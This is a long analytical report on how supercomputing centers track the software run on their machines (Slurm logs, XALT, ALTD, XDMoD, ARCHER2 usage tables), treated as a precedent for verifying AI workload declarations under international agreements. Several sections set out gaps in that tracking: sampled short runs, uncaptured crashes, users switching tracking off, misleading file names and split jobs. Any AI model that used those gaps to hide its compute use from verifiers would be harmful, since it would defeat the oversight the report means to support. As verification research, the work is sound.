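# Software usage tracking at supercomputing centers as a precedent for workload declarations

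## What supercomputing centers record, and what a workload declaration would be

A supercomputer is a large group of servers ("nodes") connected by a fast network so that one calculation can run on many of them at once. Most supercomputers used for science belong to public centers. Each center shares its machine among hundreds of researchers and records who used it, for how long and, as far as it can tell, with what software. Since about 2010, several centers have added tools that identify the software in more detail.

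The centers keep these records for their own housekeeping, but the records are now also relevant to proposals for international agreements on AI. Some of these proposals would have data center operators declare what they run and let someone else check the declarations. Nobody has yet operated such a system at scale. Scientific centers have spent years on a more limited version of the task, identifying millions of programs that other people run, and their results are some of the best available evidence on how well it can work.

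### Sharing a machine

ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer in Edinburgh until access ended on 20 November 2026, awarded computing time in the usual way. It had 5,860 nodes with 128 processor cores each. Researchers needed an award of time, called an allocation, before they could run anything. ARCHER2's access page lists the routes to one: open calls for computing time alone, a request inside an ordinary grant application, membership of a consortium for a research field, or a starter award of at most 4,000 node-hours. (A node-hour, which ARCHER2 called a compute unit, is one node for one hour.) Grant applicants also had to agree a technical assessment with the center's staff, and were asked on the form for evidence that their code ran efficiently on many processors. EPSRC, the research council for engineering and physical sciences, split its awards into six-month portions, and a project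 lost whatever it had not used by the end of each one. The councils likewise held shares of the machine. NERC (2025), the council for environmental science, puts its share at just over 20%, or 9,350,475 node-hours a year.

After receiving an allocation, the researcher wrote a job script, a short text file that specified the number of nodes, the maximum running time and the code of the budget to charge, and contained the commands to start the programs. The whole request is called a job, and each program launch inside it is a job step. On ARCHER2, the launching command was "srun". Software called the scheduler (here Slurm, which many centers use) held the job in a queue until nodes came free. According to ARCHER2's user documentation, a job's place in the queue depended mostly on its class of service, then on how long it had waited, how much its project had used the machine lately, and its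 size. When the job ended, the center charged the project for the number of nodes requested multiplied by the time the job had run. For a job that held 100 nodes for six hours, it charged 600 node-hours, even if half the nodes had sat idle.

### What the scheduler logs, and what it cannot know

Centers need only a few facts to charge for a job, but the scheduler logs far more. The manual page for SchedMD's *sacct*, the command that reads Slurm's log, lists more than a hundred fields. They include the user, the account, the number of nodes, the start and end times, the energy consumed, the working directory and the full command that submitted the job. Slurm can also keep a copy of the job script, but only if administrators have enabled this.

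The most useful field for identifying software is the name of the job step. Turner (2022) explains in *Software usage data on ARCHER2* that Slurm names each step after the executable (the program file) that the user passed to srun. The user chose that file name, so it is only a clue to the software. Robinson and Stringfellow, in *Recent enhancements to the Automatic Library Tracking Database infrastructure*, describe the same situation at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Users there could call an executable anything, such as "a.out", but the vast majority picked sensible names and kept the default names of other people's programs. A step called "namd2" was almost certainly running NAMD, a widely used program for simulating molecules.

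Even a correct program name reveals little about the computation. The log entry for a NAMD job looks much the same whatever molecule the user is simulating and whatever the reason. Centers publish breakdowns of use by scientific field, but the fields may not come from the job records. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2017) covers some 4.5 million jobs on a large machine at the University of Illinois. According to a footnote, each job's field of science was the one on file for its project's allocation, which applicants had given the center beforehand.

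### Why centers wanted more

Centers can use the scheduler's log alone to produce some of the reports that funders expect. ARCHER2's *Monthly Reporting* (2026) for April to June lists the time allocated, used and charged for each project, out of 12,772,032 node-hours available.

Answering other questions requires knowing which software ran. Hadri and Fahey, who worked at the University of Tennessee on a machine called Kraken, counted close to 800 combinations of package, version and compiler in its main installation directory alone. The staff had to maintain all of these, and they wanted to know when to make a newer version the default, which old versions they could delete, who was still running software with known bugs, and who was using software that the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy had paid for. ARCHER2's staff were still doing this kind of maintenance near the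 end of the machine's service. The *ARCHER 2 Quarterly Report* (2026), written for the machine's funder, mentions a November 2025 review of the centrally supported software, one of a periodic series.

Usage records matter even more when a center buys its next machine, because it tests candidate hardware with the programs it expects people to run. The tracking tool XALT records the executables and libraries that each job uses. In *XALT*, McLay calls the tool "mission critical" for choosing test programs at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. XALT also detected programs that should not have been running on the center's scarce large-memory nodes. In *Parallel Software usage on UK National HPC Facilities 2009-2015*, Turner labeled each known program on the UK's earlier national machines by research area, programming language and type of license, so that the research councils could see what kind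 of computing they were paying for.

One use comes closer to verification, because it compares a machine's stated purpose with records of what people did on it. Robinson and Stringfellow wanted to check whether researchers were using the machines as their allocations intended. Their example was Tödi, a Swiss system meant mainly for developing programs that run on GPUs, the chips that now also train most AI models. Actual use fell short of that purpose. Of the 153 users who had built code on Tödi, 35 had never built anything with either of the two standard GPU programming interfaces, and at most 22% of jobs could have used the GPUs. Nobody was accused of cheating, and some of those users may have had good reasons.

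Before the tracking tools, centers relied on staff impressions and user surveys. Hadri and Fahey dismissed the first as "not strictly accurate and reliable" and the second as incomplete. Robinson and Stringfellow were harsher about surveys, which they said record "opinions, and not behaviour", since users often did not know which libraries (files of ready-made code) their own programs contained. Counting how often people loaded a package from the center's software menu did not help much either, because many users loaded packages out of habit and never used them, while others reached the same software in other ways. Not everyone was convinced that automatic tracking was necessary, however. In *Software Usage on Cray Systems across Three Centers*, Hadri, Fahey and colleagues (2012) quote a suggestion that surveys, or asking users in advance which libraries they need, might be enough and cost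 less.

The surveys are the most instructive part of this history for a treaty because the responses were unchecked declarations, and they were inaccurate even though the respondents had no reason to lie. A large AI developer may not know exactly what all of its teams are running either, so a Verifier would have to expect some false declarations from honest parties.

### What a workload declaration would contain

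The terms used here come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The Prover is the party, such as a company or a government, that runs the computers and wants to show that it has kept the rules. The Verifier is the party that checks. A workload declaration is the Prover's statement of how its computers produced a given AI model or model output.

Such a declaration would contain much more than the name of a program. Baker and colleagues list the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training and usage data, the training code, and supporting details such as how heavily the hardware was used. Companies guard most of this closely, so the proposal depends on technology that would let a Verifier test the material without being able to copy it. The scope is also narrower than a supercomputing center's, because the proposal would cover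 only very large projects, on the order of thousands of AI chips running for several months.

A Verifier then has to find out whether each declared workload is what the Prover says it is, and whether the Prover has left any workloads out, either on machines the Verifier knows about or on machines it doesn't. Answering only one of these questions is of little use, since a Prover could describe nine training runs truthfully and not declare a tenth.

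Bookkeeping is one way to approach the second question, at least for known machines. Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Under this scheme, a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the Verifier confirms that the registry is correct, and the parties then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

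ARCHER2 publishes enough data to calculate how much of its capacity is missing from its software records. The 12,772,032 node-hours available from April to June 2026 are exactly what 5,848 nodes can deliver running continuously for 91 days. In September the same nodes could have delivered 4,210,560 node-hours. The software table in ARCHER2's *Current System Load* accounts for 4,001,792 of them, across 848 users and 107 projects. That leaves about 5%, or 209,000 node-hours, equivalent to 290 nodes busy all month. Those nodes were presumably idle, broken or down for maintenance, and the center had no reason to think otherwise, but a Verifier could not simply assume this.

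### Who keeps the record, and who gains by hiding

The comparison between centers and treaties has one large weakness, and it affects every piece of evidence from here on. A supercomputing center records other people's jobs on its own machine. Its staff run the scheduler and control the database, so a user can choose a misleading file name but cannot rewrite the log of nodes and hours. The user also has little to gain from trying. The charge is the same whatever the program is called, and the project has already been through a review to get its time. (There are exceptions, chiefly people running things that no reviewer would have approved.)

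A treaty party would record its own jobs. The machine, the scheduler and the database would belong to the Prover, or to companies under its jurisdiction. The count of nodes and hours, the most reliable part of a center's record, would therefore also need checking. The motive for misreporting would be different too, because an undeclared training run might bring a commercial or military lead. Baker and colleagues expect verification to face adversaries who may be "extremely capable" and "incentivized to circumvent" it.

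The centers' results show how well people can identify workloads when hardly anyone is trying to stop them. A Verifier who used the same methods on an unwilling Prover should expect to do worse, perhaps much worse.

### Coverage and attribution accuracy

Coverage and attribution accuracy are separate measures of a record's quality, and they are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of jobs or node-hours to which a record assigns a named application. Attribution accuracy is the share of those assignments that are correct. Multiplying them gives the share of use that the record correctly identifies. With 80% coverage and 95% accuracy (invented figures), a record would identify 76% of use correctly and 4% wrongly, and leave 20% unidentified.

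Turner's method for ARCHER2 shows how coverage can differ from accuracy. The tool compared the name of each job step with a library of text patterns, one or more for each known program. It put steps whose names matched nothing into a category for unidentified use, which lowered coverage, and readers could see this in the table. But a step whose name matched another program's pattern still counted as covered, and readers could not detect the mistake from the table.

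Coverage can therefore be calculated from the record. In September 2026, ARCHER2's table listed 16.2% of node-hours under "Unknown" and another 5.1% under "No srun", which apparently means jobs that never called the usual launcher. That left coverage at 78.7%. Counted by job steps, it was only 69%, so any coverage figure needs a stated unit. Deciding which labels count as identifying the software also takes some judgment. The table lists 2.0% of node-hours under "Python", which could mean almost any program written in that language.

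Attribution accuracy is harder to measure because it requires knowing, from a source outside the record, what the jobs really ran. ARCHER2's table does not report it. High coverage does not guarantee high accuracy. A tool that labeled every job as VASP, the materials-science program at the top of the September table, would have perfect coverage but be correct only about a fifth of the time.

Turner acknowledged assuming that naming errors have little effect on the overall statistics when a month contains millions of job steps. That seems fair for a center's purposes, because if a few users give their programs odd names, VASP still ranks first and the procurement decision stays the same. But a Prover's deliberate mislabeling would not average out, and a Verifier would be looking for a single large job, which a monthly average does not help to find. The largest job on ARCHER2 in both December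 2021 and January 2022 ran on 524,288 cores, about 70% of the machine, and the tool could not identify the program in either month.

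## How the tracking tools work and what they miss by design

ARCHER2's software table depends on the names that users gave their program files. Several other centers wanted better evidence, so they altered the commands that users need to build and start programs. The altered commands do their usual work and also record which libraries went into a program and when someone ran it. These records are far more detailed than a file name but still incomplete, mostly by choice, because the designers wanted useful statistics without slowing anyone's work or overloading a database.

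### From the library database to XALT

To build a program, a researcher runs a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler then calls a linker, which combines the pieces with the libraries they need and writes the executable. In static linking, the linker copies the library's code into the executable. In dynamic linking, it only records that the program must load a shared library each time it starts. Centers found statically linked libraries especially hard to count, because the program doesn't load a separate file for them when it runs.

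Fahey, Jones and Hadri (2010), in *The Automatic Library Tracking Database*, got around this by intercepting the linker command. Their tool ran on Cray XT5 supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Zhao describes the steps in *Automatic Library Tracking Database at NERSC*. A script replaced the linker command. It saved the full list of library files in a database, ran the real linker, and wrote an identification number into the new executable. A second script replaced the command that launches programs on the compute nodes. It read the number from the executable and saved it with the job's details. Staff could then look up the libraries and their versions in any numbered program that had run.

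One of Zhao's examples shows why this is better than matching names. The lookup tool was given a file called "gvasp5.3.2". From the stamp, it found the record of the day in January 2013 when a user had linked the program, under the name "vasp", and it listed about thirty library files, including version 3.3.0.1 of a common mathematics library. The file had a new name by then, and this made no difference. (The stamp itself was a few lines of plain text. It was enough to find a record with, but Zhao describes no protection against forgery.)

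NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing center in Berkeley, adopted the tool in 2012. Each time one of the center's more than 6,000 active users ran the linker, the tool contacted the same database server, which soon began to overload and malfunction often. The system administrators also disliked having such a basic command depend on an outside machine. Zhao's version therefore wrote each record to a file, and a scheduled task moved the files into the database every five minutes.

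At NERSC, Zhao also added a few lines to the launch script to save users' input files for VASP, the program that used the most computing time there, so that staff could see which types of calculation were most common. Unlike a program's name and libraries, an input file specifies the calculation. Of the records that these tools' documents describe, these input files come closest to the contents of a workload declaration, but NERSC collected them only for VASP.

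Meanwhile, the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) had its own tool, Lariat, which recorded the software packages users had loaded and the path of each program they started with the center's launch command, "ibrun". Its successor, XALT, was a joint project of Fahey and TACC's Robert McLay. *User Environment Tracking and Problem Detection with XALT* (Agrawal, Fahey and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a way to learn about researchers' software needs and to alert users and staff to configuration problems as they happened.

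The first version of XALT still replaced both the linker and the launch command. Launch commands differ between centers, and each one needed its own replacement, or wrapper. In slides from 2017, McLay and two co-authors celebrated getting rid of these: "Correct wrappers were a nightmare!" The wrappers also missed jobs. *Practical implementation of monitoring on Cray systems* (Rusu, Piccinali and Peretti-Pezzi, 2018) reports that on Piz Daint, the Swiss national machine, XALT recorded nothing when a job never called the launch command or when a single launch started several different programs, and it sometimes lost steps from jobs that had many. XALT 2 kept the replacement linker but detected running programs another way.

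### What happens when someone builds a program

XALT's part in building a program is much like that of its predecessor. The compiler calls XALT's script in place of the linker.

The script adds a stamp, which the maintainers call a watermark, to the executable, saves a record of the shared libraries involved, and runs the real linker. According to the XALT documentation, a center can also have it record which library functions the executable contains, though the program may never use some of them.

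The stamp changes the file, which occasionally causes problems. For example, building the GNU compiler from source happens in stages, and the last check compares the output of two stages bit for bit. The stamps make the two differ, so the build fails. XALT's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends switching XALT off before building.

### What happens when someone runs it

Linux executables contain one list of functions to run before the main program and another to run after it. XALT adds a function to each list through preloading, a Linux feature that makes each dynamically linked program load an extra library first. The XALT overview demonstrates this with a program that prints "Hello World!". With a library preloaded, the unmodified program prints an extra line before the greeting and another after it. Preloading therefore works on programs that users built elsewhere and that carry no stamp.

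XALT's first function decides whether to track the run and, for some programs, writes a start record. Its second function can write an end record when the program finishes. For either record, XALT starts a small separate program that collects the command line, the user's settings and the operating system's information about the running process. This produces a short text file that lists the run time, the number of tasks and the shared libraries. The center gathers these files, or sends their contents through the system log, and loads the data into a database.

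Another table translates file paths into the names of software packages. In McLay's example, a path ending in "libhdf5.so.9" maps to version 1.8.14 of a package for storing scientific data, and to the compiler that built it.

XALT's maintainers say it takes less than 0.01 seconds for each run it records. Storage has been the harder problem. In 2017, the largest table in McLay's database contained users' settings, around 250 for every job. It held 2.1 billion rows and took up about 200 gigabytes, over forty times as much space as the main table of runs. McLay's team planned to cut the number of settings to between 20 and 30 per job, and the maintainers now recommend no more than 10.

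### The tests a program must pass

Before XALT records anything, its first function puts the program through a series of tests, and a program that fails any of them leaves no record:

- **Tracking is on.** There is a general switch, and separate ones for programs that use MPI and programs that do not. (MPI, the Message Passing Interface, is the standard way for many copies of a program, called tasks, to work on one calculation across several nodes.)
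- **This is the first task.** In an MPI program, XALT looks only at the first of the tasks, which may number thousands.
- **The host name is acceptable.** Most centers record runs on the compute nodes only, and not on the login nodes where users edit files and prepare jobs.
- **The path is acceptable.** Each center writes a list of patterns for the locations of programs to keep or skip, and the first pattern that matches decides.

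The path test filters out most irrelevant programs. XALT's *Creating a config.py file for your site* includes sample patterns from TACC that keep a few system commands, such as the file-copying command, and skip the rest. They also skip compilers, the helper programs that start MPI jobs, and the throwaway test programs that build tools generate by the hundred.

The first-task rule usually loses little information, because the tasks of an MPI program are normally copies of the same executable. But some launches combine different programs, such as an ocean model and an atmosphere model that exchange data as they run. In those cases XALT records only the program that runs as the first task, as McLay acknowledges in the slides.

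XALT also has a separate setting for tracking GPU use. The sample settings in its installation guide leave this off, with a note on how to turn it on. A center that copied the sample would still record programs that run on GPUs but, unfortunately for tracking AI workloads, would not get XALT's extra information about their GPU use.

### Sampling short runs

Even after these tests, there can be too many runs to record. A single job may start millions of very short programs, and XALT's maintainers consider it "extremely difficult" to track every execution, although they think it might be possible with a great deal of hardware. XALT therefore lets a center record a random sample. If a center doesn't use sampling, XALT records every run that passes the tests and finishes.

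TACC publishes its own rules. The chance of a record depends on how long the program ran, whether it used MPI, and how many tasks it had:

| Run time | Non-MPI program | MPI program, up to 127 tasks | MPI program, 128 tasks or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Always |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Always |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 1 in 100 | Always | Always |
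| Over 2 hours | Always | Always | Always |

Suppose a researcher runs a non-MPI program 10,000 times, for 20 minutes each time. If each run has a 0.0001 probability of leaving a record, the expected number of records is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The chance of no records is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. If each run had a node to itself, the work would total 3,333 node-hours, not far below the largest starter award on ARCHER2.

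This hardly matters for statistics. An analyst can count each recorded short run as 10,000 runs (in general, as 1/*p* runs), and the total will be right on average. The typical relative error is about 1/√(*Np*), where *N* is the true number of runs. If a center's users make 10 million short runs in total, the sample will contain about 1,000 of them, and the estimate will typically be off by around 3%, which is accurate enough for deciding which software to support.

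The same formula gives an error of about 100% for the researcher with 10,000 runs. The estimate would have a 37% chance of being zero, a 37% chance of being correct, and would otherwise be at least double the true number. Someone who ran the program only 100 times would have a 1% chance of appearing in the records. Weighting can't fix this, because it can't be applied to runs that left no record. TACC can therefore use its sample to estimate how much people use a piece of software, but not to determine whether anyone used it, which is often what a Verifier looking for undeclared work would want to know.

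The missing runs do not vanish completely, because the scheduler's log would still show the 3,333 node-hours, as unidentified use.

TACC records every large MPI program instead of sampling them, because they matter most to the center and are few enough to record. The threshold of 128 tasks is low for ordinary processors, since a program running one task per core reaches it by filling a single ARCHER2 node. A GPU program running one task per GPU would need 128 GPUs to reach it. The projects that Baker and colleagues want declarations for would use thousands of chips, so any that ran as one MPI program would be far above the threshold.

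For Python, R and MATLAB, the name of the executable identifies only the language, so XALT also uses hooks to record which packages a script loads while it runs. It attaches the list to the record of the run. By default XALT tracks all runs of these three programs, but a center can choose a lower percentage. The configuration guide also lists them among the programs sampled by run time, so a center that uses both rules may record fewer runs than it would under either one alone.

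Centers can also filter the packages. The guide's sample patterns skip Python's built-in packages and anything installed in a user's home directory. This keeps the list short, but a package that a researcher wrote or installed personally may be more informative than the ones the center provides.

Since version 2.10.26, a center can also discard a chosen share of records just before they enter the database. A missing record can therefore mean that nobody ran the program, that the program failed one of the tests, that it was left out of the sample, or that the center discarded the record.

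### Programs that never finish

A run marked "always" in TACC's table can still go unrecorded. XALT cannot measure a program's run time until the program ends, so for any run subject to sampling it writes only an end record. If the program crashes or the scheduler stops it, XALT's second function never runs and there is no record, however long the program had been running.

XALT's maintainers note that many long MPI programs never end by themselves. Researchers let them run until the job reaches its time limit and the scheduler kills them. XALT therefore writes a start record for large MPI programs. Under TACC's settings, a program that runs for two days and hits its limit leaves a start record without an end time if it has 128 tasks, but no record at all if it has 127.

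XALT can catch the signal that the operating system sends to a failing program and then write the end record. The maintainers have left this feature off by default since version 2.10.2 because it was unreliable for MPI programs. XALT monitors only the first task, so it misses failures in the others, and the scheduler's warning does not always reach the program.

Rusu and colleagues had a related problem on Piz Daint, where XALT recorded the wrong run time for canceled jobs. They expected XALT 2 to capture the jobs that the old launch command had missed, but not to correct the run times. Combining XALT's records with the scheduler's log can correct them, since the log shows when each job stopped.

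### Static programs, containers and users who opt out

Preloading works only on programs that load shared libraries. A fully static program loads none, so XALT can track it only if someone built it with XALT's linker, which puts the tracking functions inside the executable. The maintainers say they cannot track static programs built elsewhere.

A container packages a program with most of the system files it needs, so that the program runs the same way on any machine. XALT's library comes from the host system and may not be compatible with the files in the container. According to XALT's list of new features, version 3.2 was the first to build libraries that are safe to use in containers made with Apptainer, a common container tool at supercomputing centers. Each center can turn this option off when it installs XALT. Programs in containers may go unrecorded at centers that have turned it off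 or that use older versions.

Users sometimes have good reasons to switch XALT off. IT4Innovations' *Apptainer*, a help page from the Czech national supercomputing center, advises users to do this if they have trouble with a container. Toonen (2025), writing to the XALT mailing list from Argonne National Laboratory, describes conflicts with Conda, a popular tool for installing Python software. Conda may install a newer version of an encryption library than XALT expects. Toonen also reports that XALT crashed when someone had copied or renamed the standard command shell, because the pattern that normally excluded the shell no longer matched.

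XALT's maintainers say they cannot force users to keep it on. TACC loads it automatically when a user logs in, but the user can unload it. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility tells users how to turn it off and asks them to email the reason.

According to Argonne's documentation, XALT also runs with the user's identity and permissions, so the record of a program begins in a process that belongs to the user. XALT's records could therefore help an honest Prover prepare a declaration, but a Verifier would need other evidence that nobody had left anything out.

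### Where XALT runs now

XALT is still in use, though centers run very different versions. Version 3.2 is the newest in the documentation's list of features. *Xalt version 3.0.1*, an entry in the software catalog of ACCESS, the US program that gives researchers access to shared computers, lists that version as in production on Jetstream2 at Indiana University. In December 2025, Purdue RCAC's *Software* listed version 2.10.45 on the university's Anvil machine, but only version 1.1.2, which predates the switch to preloading, on two others. These lists show what a center has installed, but not how much it records. Argonne had XALT on its Polaris supercomputer in June 2026, and TACC was still using it that spring.

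Like much scientific software, XALT has depended heavily on one person, McLay. McLay announced plans to retire fully on 10 October 2025, with a last project meeting the day before. The project's home page still listed monthly meetings in July 2026. A treaty that relied on software like this would need to fund its upkeep, because each new container format or Python installer can create another gap in tracking.

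### Joining the records: XDMoD and SUPReMM

XDMoD (XD Metrics on Demand) combines records such as XALT's database, which contains little about how a program used the machine, and the scheduler's log, which contains little about which program ran. The National Science Foundation funded the University at Buffalo in 2010 to develop XDMoD for the national network of research supercomputers. By 2015, more than 60 institutions had installed the open-source version.

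*Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Gallo, White and colleagues, 2015) describes how XDMoD works. XDMoD uses the scheduler's accounting records to report the number of jobs, processor time and waiting time, which staff can break down by institution, field of science or lead researcher. A component called SUPReMM adds measurements of each job's performance. On TACC's machines, these came from TACC_Stats, which took readings of processor activity, memory, storage and network traffic on every compute node at the start and end of each job and every ten minutes in between. The name of the application came from Lariat, and later from XALT. SUPReMM compared the path of the executable with a list of 121 widely used applications and labeled the job when it found a match.

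The performance readings have an advantage for verification that XALT's records lack. The scheduler and the node's own timer start the collector, so it runs outside the user's program and needs no cooperation from it. A user who gives a program a false name does not thereby change how much memory it uses or how much data it sends over the network. (The operator of the machine still controls the collector.)

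Gallo and colleagues examined all 1,683,850 jobs that ran for more than a minute on TACC's Stampede supercomputer in 2014. SUPReMM had identified the application in 969,641 of them, or 58%. Another 14% had an executable name, such as "main" or "data", that matched nothing on the list. The remaining 475,280 jobs, or 28%, had no application data, mostly because users had started their programs without ibrun. For those jobs, TACC knew who had used which nodes and how heavily the processors had been used, but not which software had run.

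## How much use the production records can name

Stampede's records could identify the application for 58% of jobs in 2014, and ARCHER2's could for 79% of node-hours in September 2026. These figures are hard to compare because the share of jobs and the share of node-hours can differ by more than 30 percentage points on a single machine. Several centers have published similar figures, and comparing them mostly means working out what each center counted.

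### How ARCHER2 matched names to programs

The documentation for *SCUA*, ARCHER2's open-source analysis tool, describes two stages. A script extracts the job steps for a chosen period from Slurm's database, and a second program matches their names to applications. The stages are separate, so someone can copy the extracted data to another computer and repeat the matching there. A Verifier with a trustworthy copy of a scheduler's log could do the matching with different patterns instead of relying on the operator's labels.

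ARCHER2's patterns built on those for its predecessor, ARCHER. Turner's tool for ARCHER saved every name that matched no pattern and added up the time spent under it. Staff could then look into the names with the most time, and Turner wrote in 2015 that raising coverage depended entirely on contacting users to ask what they were running. Data collection on ARCHER was cruder than on ARCHER2. It checked which programs were running once an hour, so it could miss a short run.

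Extra commands can cause errors, as misleading file names do. In the 2022 description of ARCHER2's method, Turner notes that the tool can't assign a step correctly when a user puts another command in front of the program, such as "time", which measures how long something takes to run.

The node-hours are also approximate. ARCHER2 gave each job whole nodes, but when a step used fewer than 128 cores, the tool counted only those cores. A one-core program running alone on a node for 128 hours would appear in the software table as one node-hour, although ARCHER2 charged the project for 128. Some of the 5% of capacity missing from the September table may therefore be unused cores on occupied nodes rather than idle nodes.

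### The September 2026 table

Four labels in ARCHER2's table for September say little or nothing about which software ran:

| Label | Node-hours | Share of use | Users | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 649,613 | 16.2% | 428 | 80 |
| No srun | 204,601 | 5.1% | 674 | 89 |
| Python | 79,173 | 2.0% | 83 | 36 |
| a.out | 4,277 | 0.1% | 6 | 3 |
| **These four together** | **937,664** | **23.4%** | | |
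| VASP, for comparison | 824,695 | 20.6% | 148 | 13 |

Together they account for more use than VASP, the largest named program. Over the month's 720 hours, 937,664 node-hours equal about 1,300 nodes running continuously.

SCUA's documentation doesn't define the label "No srun", which apparently covers jobs that never called the usual launcher. This can happen if the user starts a program directly in the job script, or if the script fails before it reaches the launch command. Such jobs are evidently normal, since 674 of the 848 users ran at least one in September.

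Unidentified use was just as widespread, with half of all users and three quarters of all projects having some use listed under "Unknown". A Verifier that treated every unidentified program as suspicious would have to investigate half the machine's users, nearly all of whom were probably doing the research they had applied to do.

Much of this use came from large runs. The table gives the typical size of job steps, weighted by node-hours. Half of the "Unknown" node-hours went to steps on 2,048 cores or more, twice the figure for the machine as a whole, and a quarter went to steps on at least 16,384 cores, or 128 nodes. The "a.out" row is stranger. Compilers give a program this name when the user doesn't choose one, so it suggests a quick test. Yet at least half of the row's node-hours came from runs on 131,072 cores, which is 1,024 nodes. In other words, for two hours or more that month,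 over a sixth of the UK's national supercomputer was running something called "a.out". The month's largest entry of all, at 2,000 nodes, is under "No srun". (In February 2026, by contrast, two named programs, LAMMPS and OpenSBLI, both appear at the largest size.)

The nodes in this table had ordinary processors and no GPUs, so nobody could have hidden a large AI training run on them. But if a data center with 10,000 AI chips had the same share of vague labels, its records would leave about 2,300 chips' worth of use unexplained. That is in the range of the projects that Baker and colleagues want operators to declare.

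### Why the share changes

Coverage in September was fairly good. In ARCHER2's table for February 2026, the same four labels account for 31.1% of node-hours, or about 1,800 nodes running all month. "Unknown" alone accounts for 21.0%, more than VASP. Coverage in February is much lower when counted by job steps, at only 39%, and 59% of the month's five million steps are "Unknown".

The unidentified shares of job steps and node-hours can move in opposite directions. Between December 2021 and January 2022, according to Turner's tables, the unidentified share of node-hours fell from 23.2% to 16.3%, while the unidentified share of job steps rose from 4% to 32%. Some researchers run so many small steps that they can dominate the count. In December, CASTEP, a materials-science program, accounted for 81% of steps but 2.9% of use.

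*Software use on ARCHER2* (Turner, 2021) reports the lowest unidentified share, 11.7%, for April 2021, when only 1,024 of the machine's nodes were in service. This figure probably makes the method look more effective than it is, because one chemistry program, CP2K, used 30.9% of the time that month, much of it in single-core runs that Turner thought might come from one user. Without CP2K, the unidentified share is 16.9%, close to the figure for the following January.

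The categories have also changed. The tables for 2021 and 2022 have one row for unidentified use and none for "No srun", so those jobs may have been left out or counted in another row. January 2022's 16.3% could therefore correspond to September 2026's 16.2% for "Unknown" alone, which would mean no change in nearly five years, or to the 21.3% for "Unknown" and "No srun" together, which would mean that coverage had got worse. Either way, coverage doesn't seem to have improved. "Python" grew from 0.1% of use in April 2021 to between 2% and 3% in each of the later tables, so more of the use counted as covered is now identified only by its language.

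### Coverage at other centers

According to Turner's 2015 paper, the tool could typically assign more than 70% of core-hours to known applications. On HECToR, the UK's national machine before ARCHER, the unidentified share was between 24% and 30%, depending on the phase of the machine. On ARCHER it was 19.4%. Staff planned to work with users to reduce this share, but ARCHER2's *Research Software Use on ARCHER*, which covers June 2014 to April 2020, still reports a share of around 20%.

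The same article suggests why progress was hard. The ten most-used programs accounted for about 55% of use, the top 20 for 68%, and the top 40 for 78%. The center had patterns for 68 packages, and the last 28 added only about two percentage points. The remaining fifth of use must have come mostly from programs that each used very little time or that only a few people had, and staff would have needed many more patterns to identify them.

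The identified share was higher on Blue Waters, where Jones and colleagues could categorize over 90% of the node-hours between April 2013 and September 2016. Another 7.8% had names that they didn't recognize, and only 0.9% lacked launch data. The machine's mix of work was easier to categorize, with 120 to 130 projects at a time and about two thirds of the node-hours used by the ten largest applications. But the report's lists of applications include vague entries such as "INTERACTIVE", "SYSTEM TESTING", "INDUSTRY (various applications)" and "unknown (ran under a debugger)". If these count toward the 90%, the share of use with a specific program name was somewhat lower.

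*A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) covers a group of US research supercomputers from July 2011 to September 2017. It identifies the software for only about 39% of use. For another 15.6%, the program's name was known but couldn't be matched to an application. Eight of the machines supplied job-level performance data, but others, such as Bridges and Jetstream, had no collection in place, which probably explains much of the remaining 45% or so.

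Triolith, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) in Linköping, Sweden, appears to have the best record. In a sample of 186 nodes over a month in August and September 2014, programs that the analysis didn't recognize used only 6.7% of core-hours. "Python" accounted for another 1.8%, and "a.out" for 1.5%. But the analyst also compared the total with what 186 nodes could have delivered in 30 days, which is rare in these reports. The log contained only 75–85% of that, although Triolith was almost always more than 90% busy.

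The analyst suspected the filter that removed processes shorter than six minutes. Some scientific programs start a new process for each round of a calculation, so a job lasting many hours can consist entirely of short processes and be left out of the statistics. XALT's sampling of short runs can have a similar effect. If the true level of use was 90%, between 6% and 17% of the core-hours people used were missing from the log, and coverage of actual use would be between 78% and 88% instead of 93%.

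| Machine and period | Unit | Named | Name not recognized | No program name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECToR, three phases | Core-hours | 70–76% | 24–30% | Not separated |
| ARCHER, to 2015 | Core-hours | 81% | 19% | Not separated |
| Blue Waters, 2013–2016 | Node-hours | Over 90% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| Stampede, 2014 | Jobs | 57.6% | 14.2% | 28.2% |
| Triolith, one month in 2014 | Core-hours in the log | 93% | 6.7% | Not measured |
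| NSF machines, 2011–2017 | Use | About 39% | 15.6% | About 45% (remainder) |
| ARCHER2, April 2021 | Node-hours | 88.3% | 11.7% | Not separated |
| ARCHER2, December 2021 | Node-hours | 76.8% | 23.2% | Not separated |
| ARCHER2, January 2022 | Node-hours | 83.7% | 16.3% | Not separated |
| ARCHER2, February 2026 | Node-hours | 71.9% | 21.0% | 7.2% |
| ARCHER2, September 2026 | Node-hours | 78.7% | 16.2% | 5.1% |

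The last column varies most. It probably depends more on how a center collects launch data than on what its users run. On Stampede, users could bypass the launch command that recorded the names. On Blue Waters, the launcher that came with the machine kept a log, which missed almost nothing. A treaty could require a launcher of this kind. Unrecognized names are harder to get rid of because they depend on what people choose to write and run.

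The figures for Blue Waters also suggest that a Verifier could do without complete coverage. On the machine's ordinary nodes, the largest 3% of jobs used 90% of the node-hours. A Verifier could not feasibly look into every small program, but if it were interested only in large projects, it could ignore most jobs and still account for most of the computing. It would need a way to detect when someone had split a large project into many small jobs.

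### What the Swiss center added

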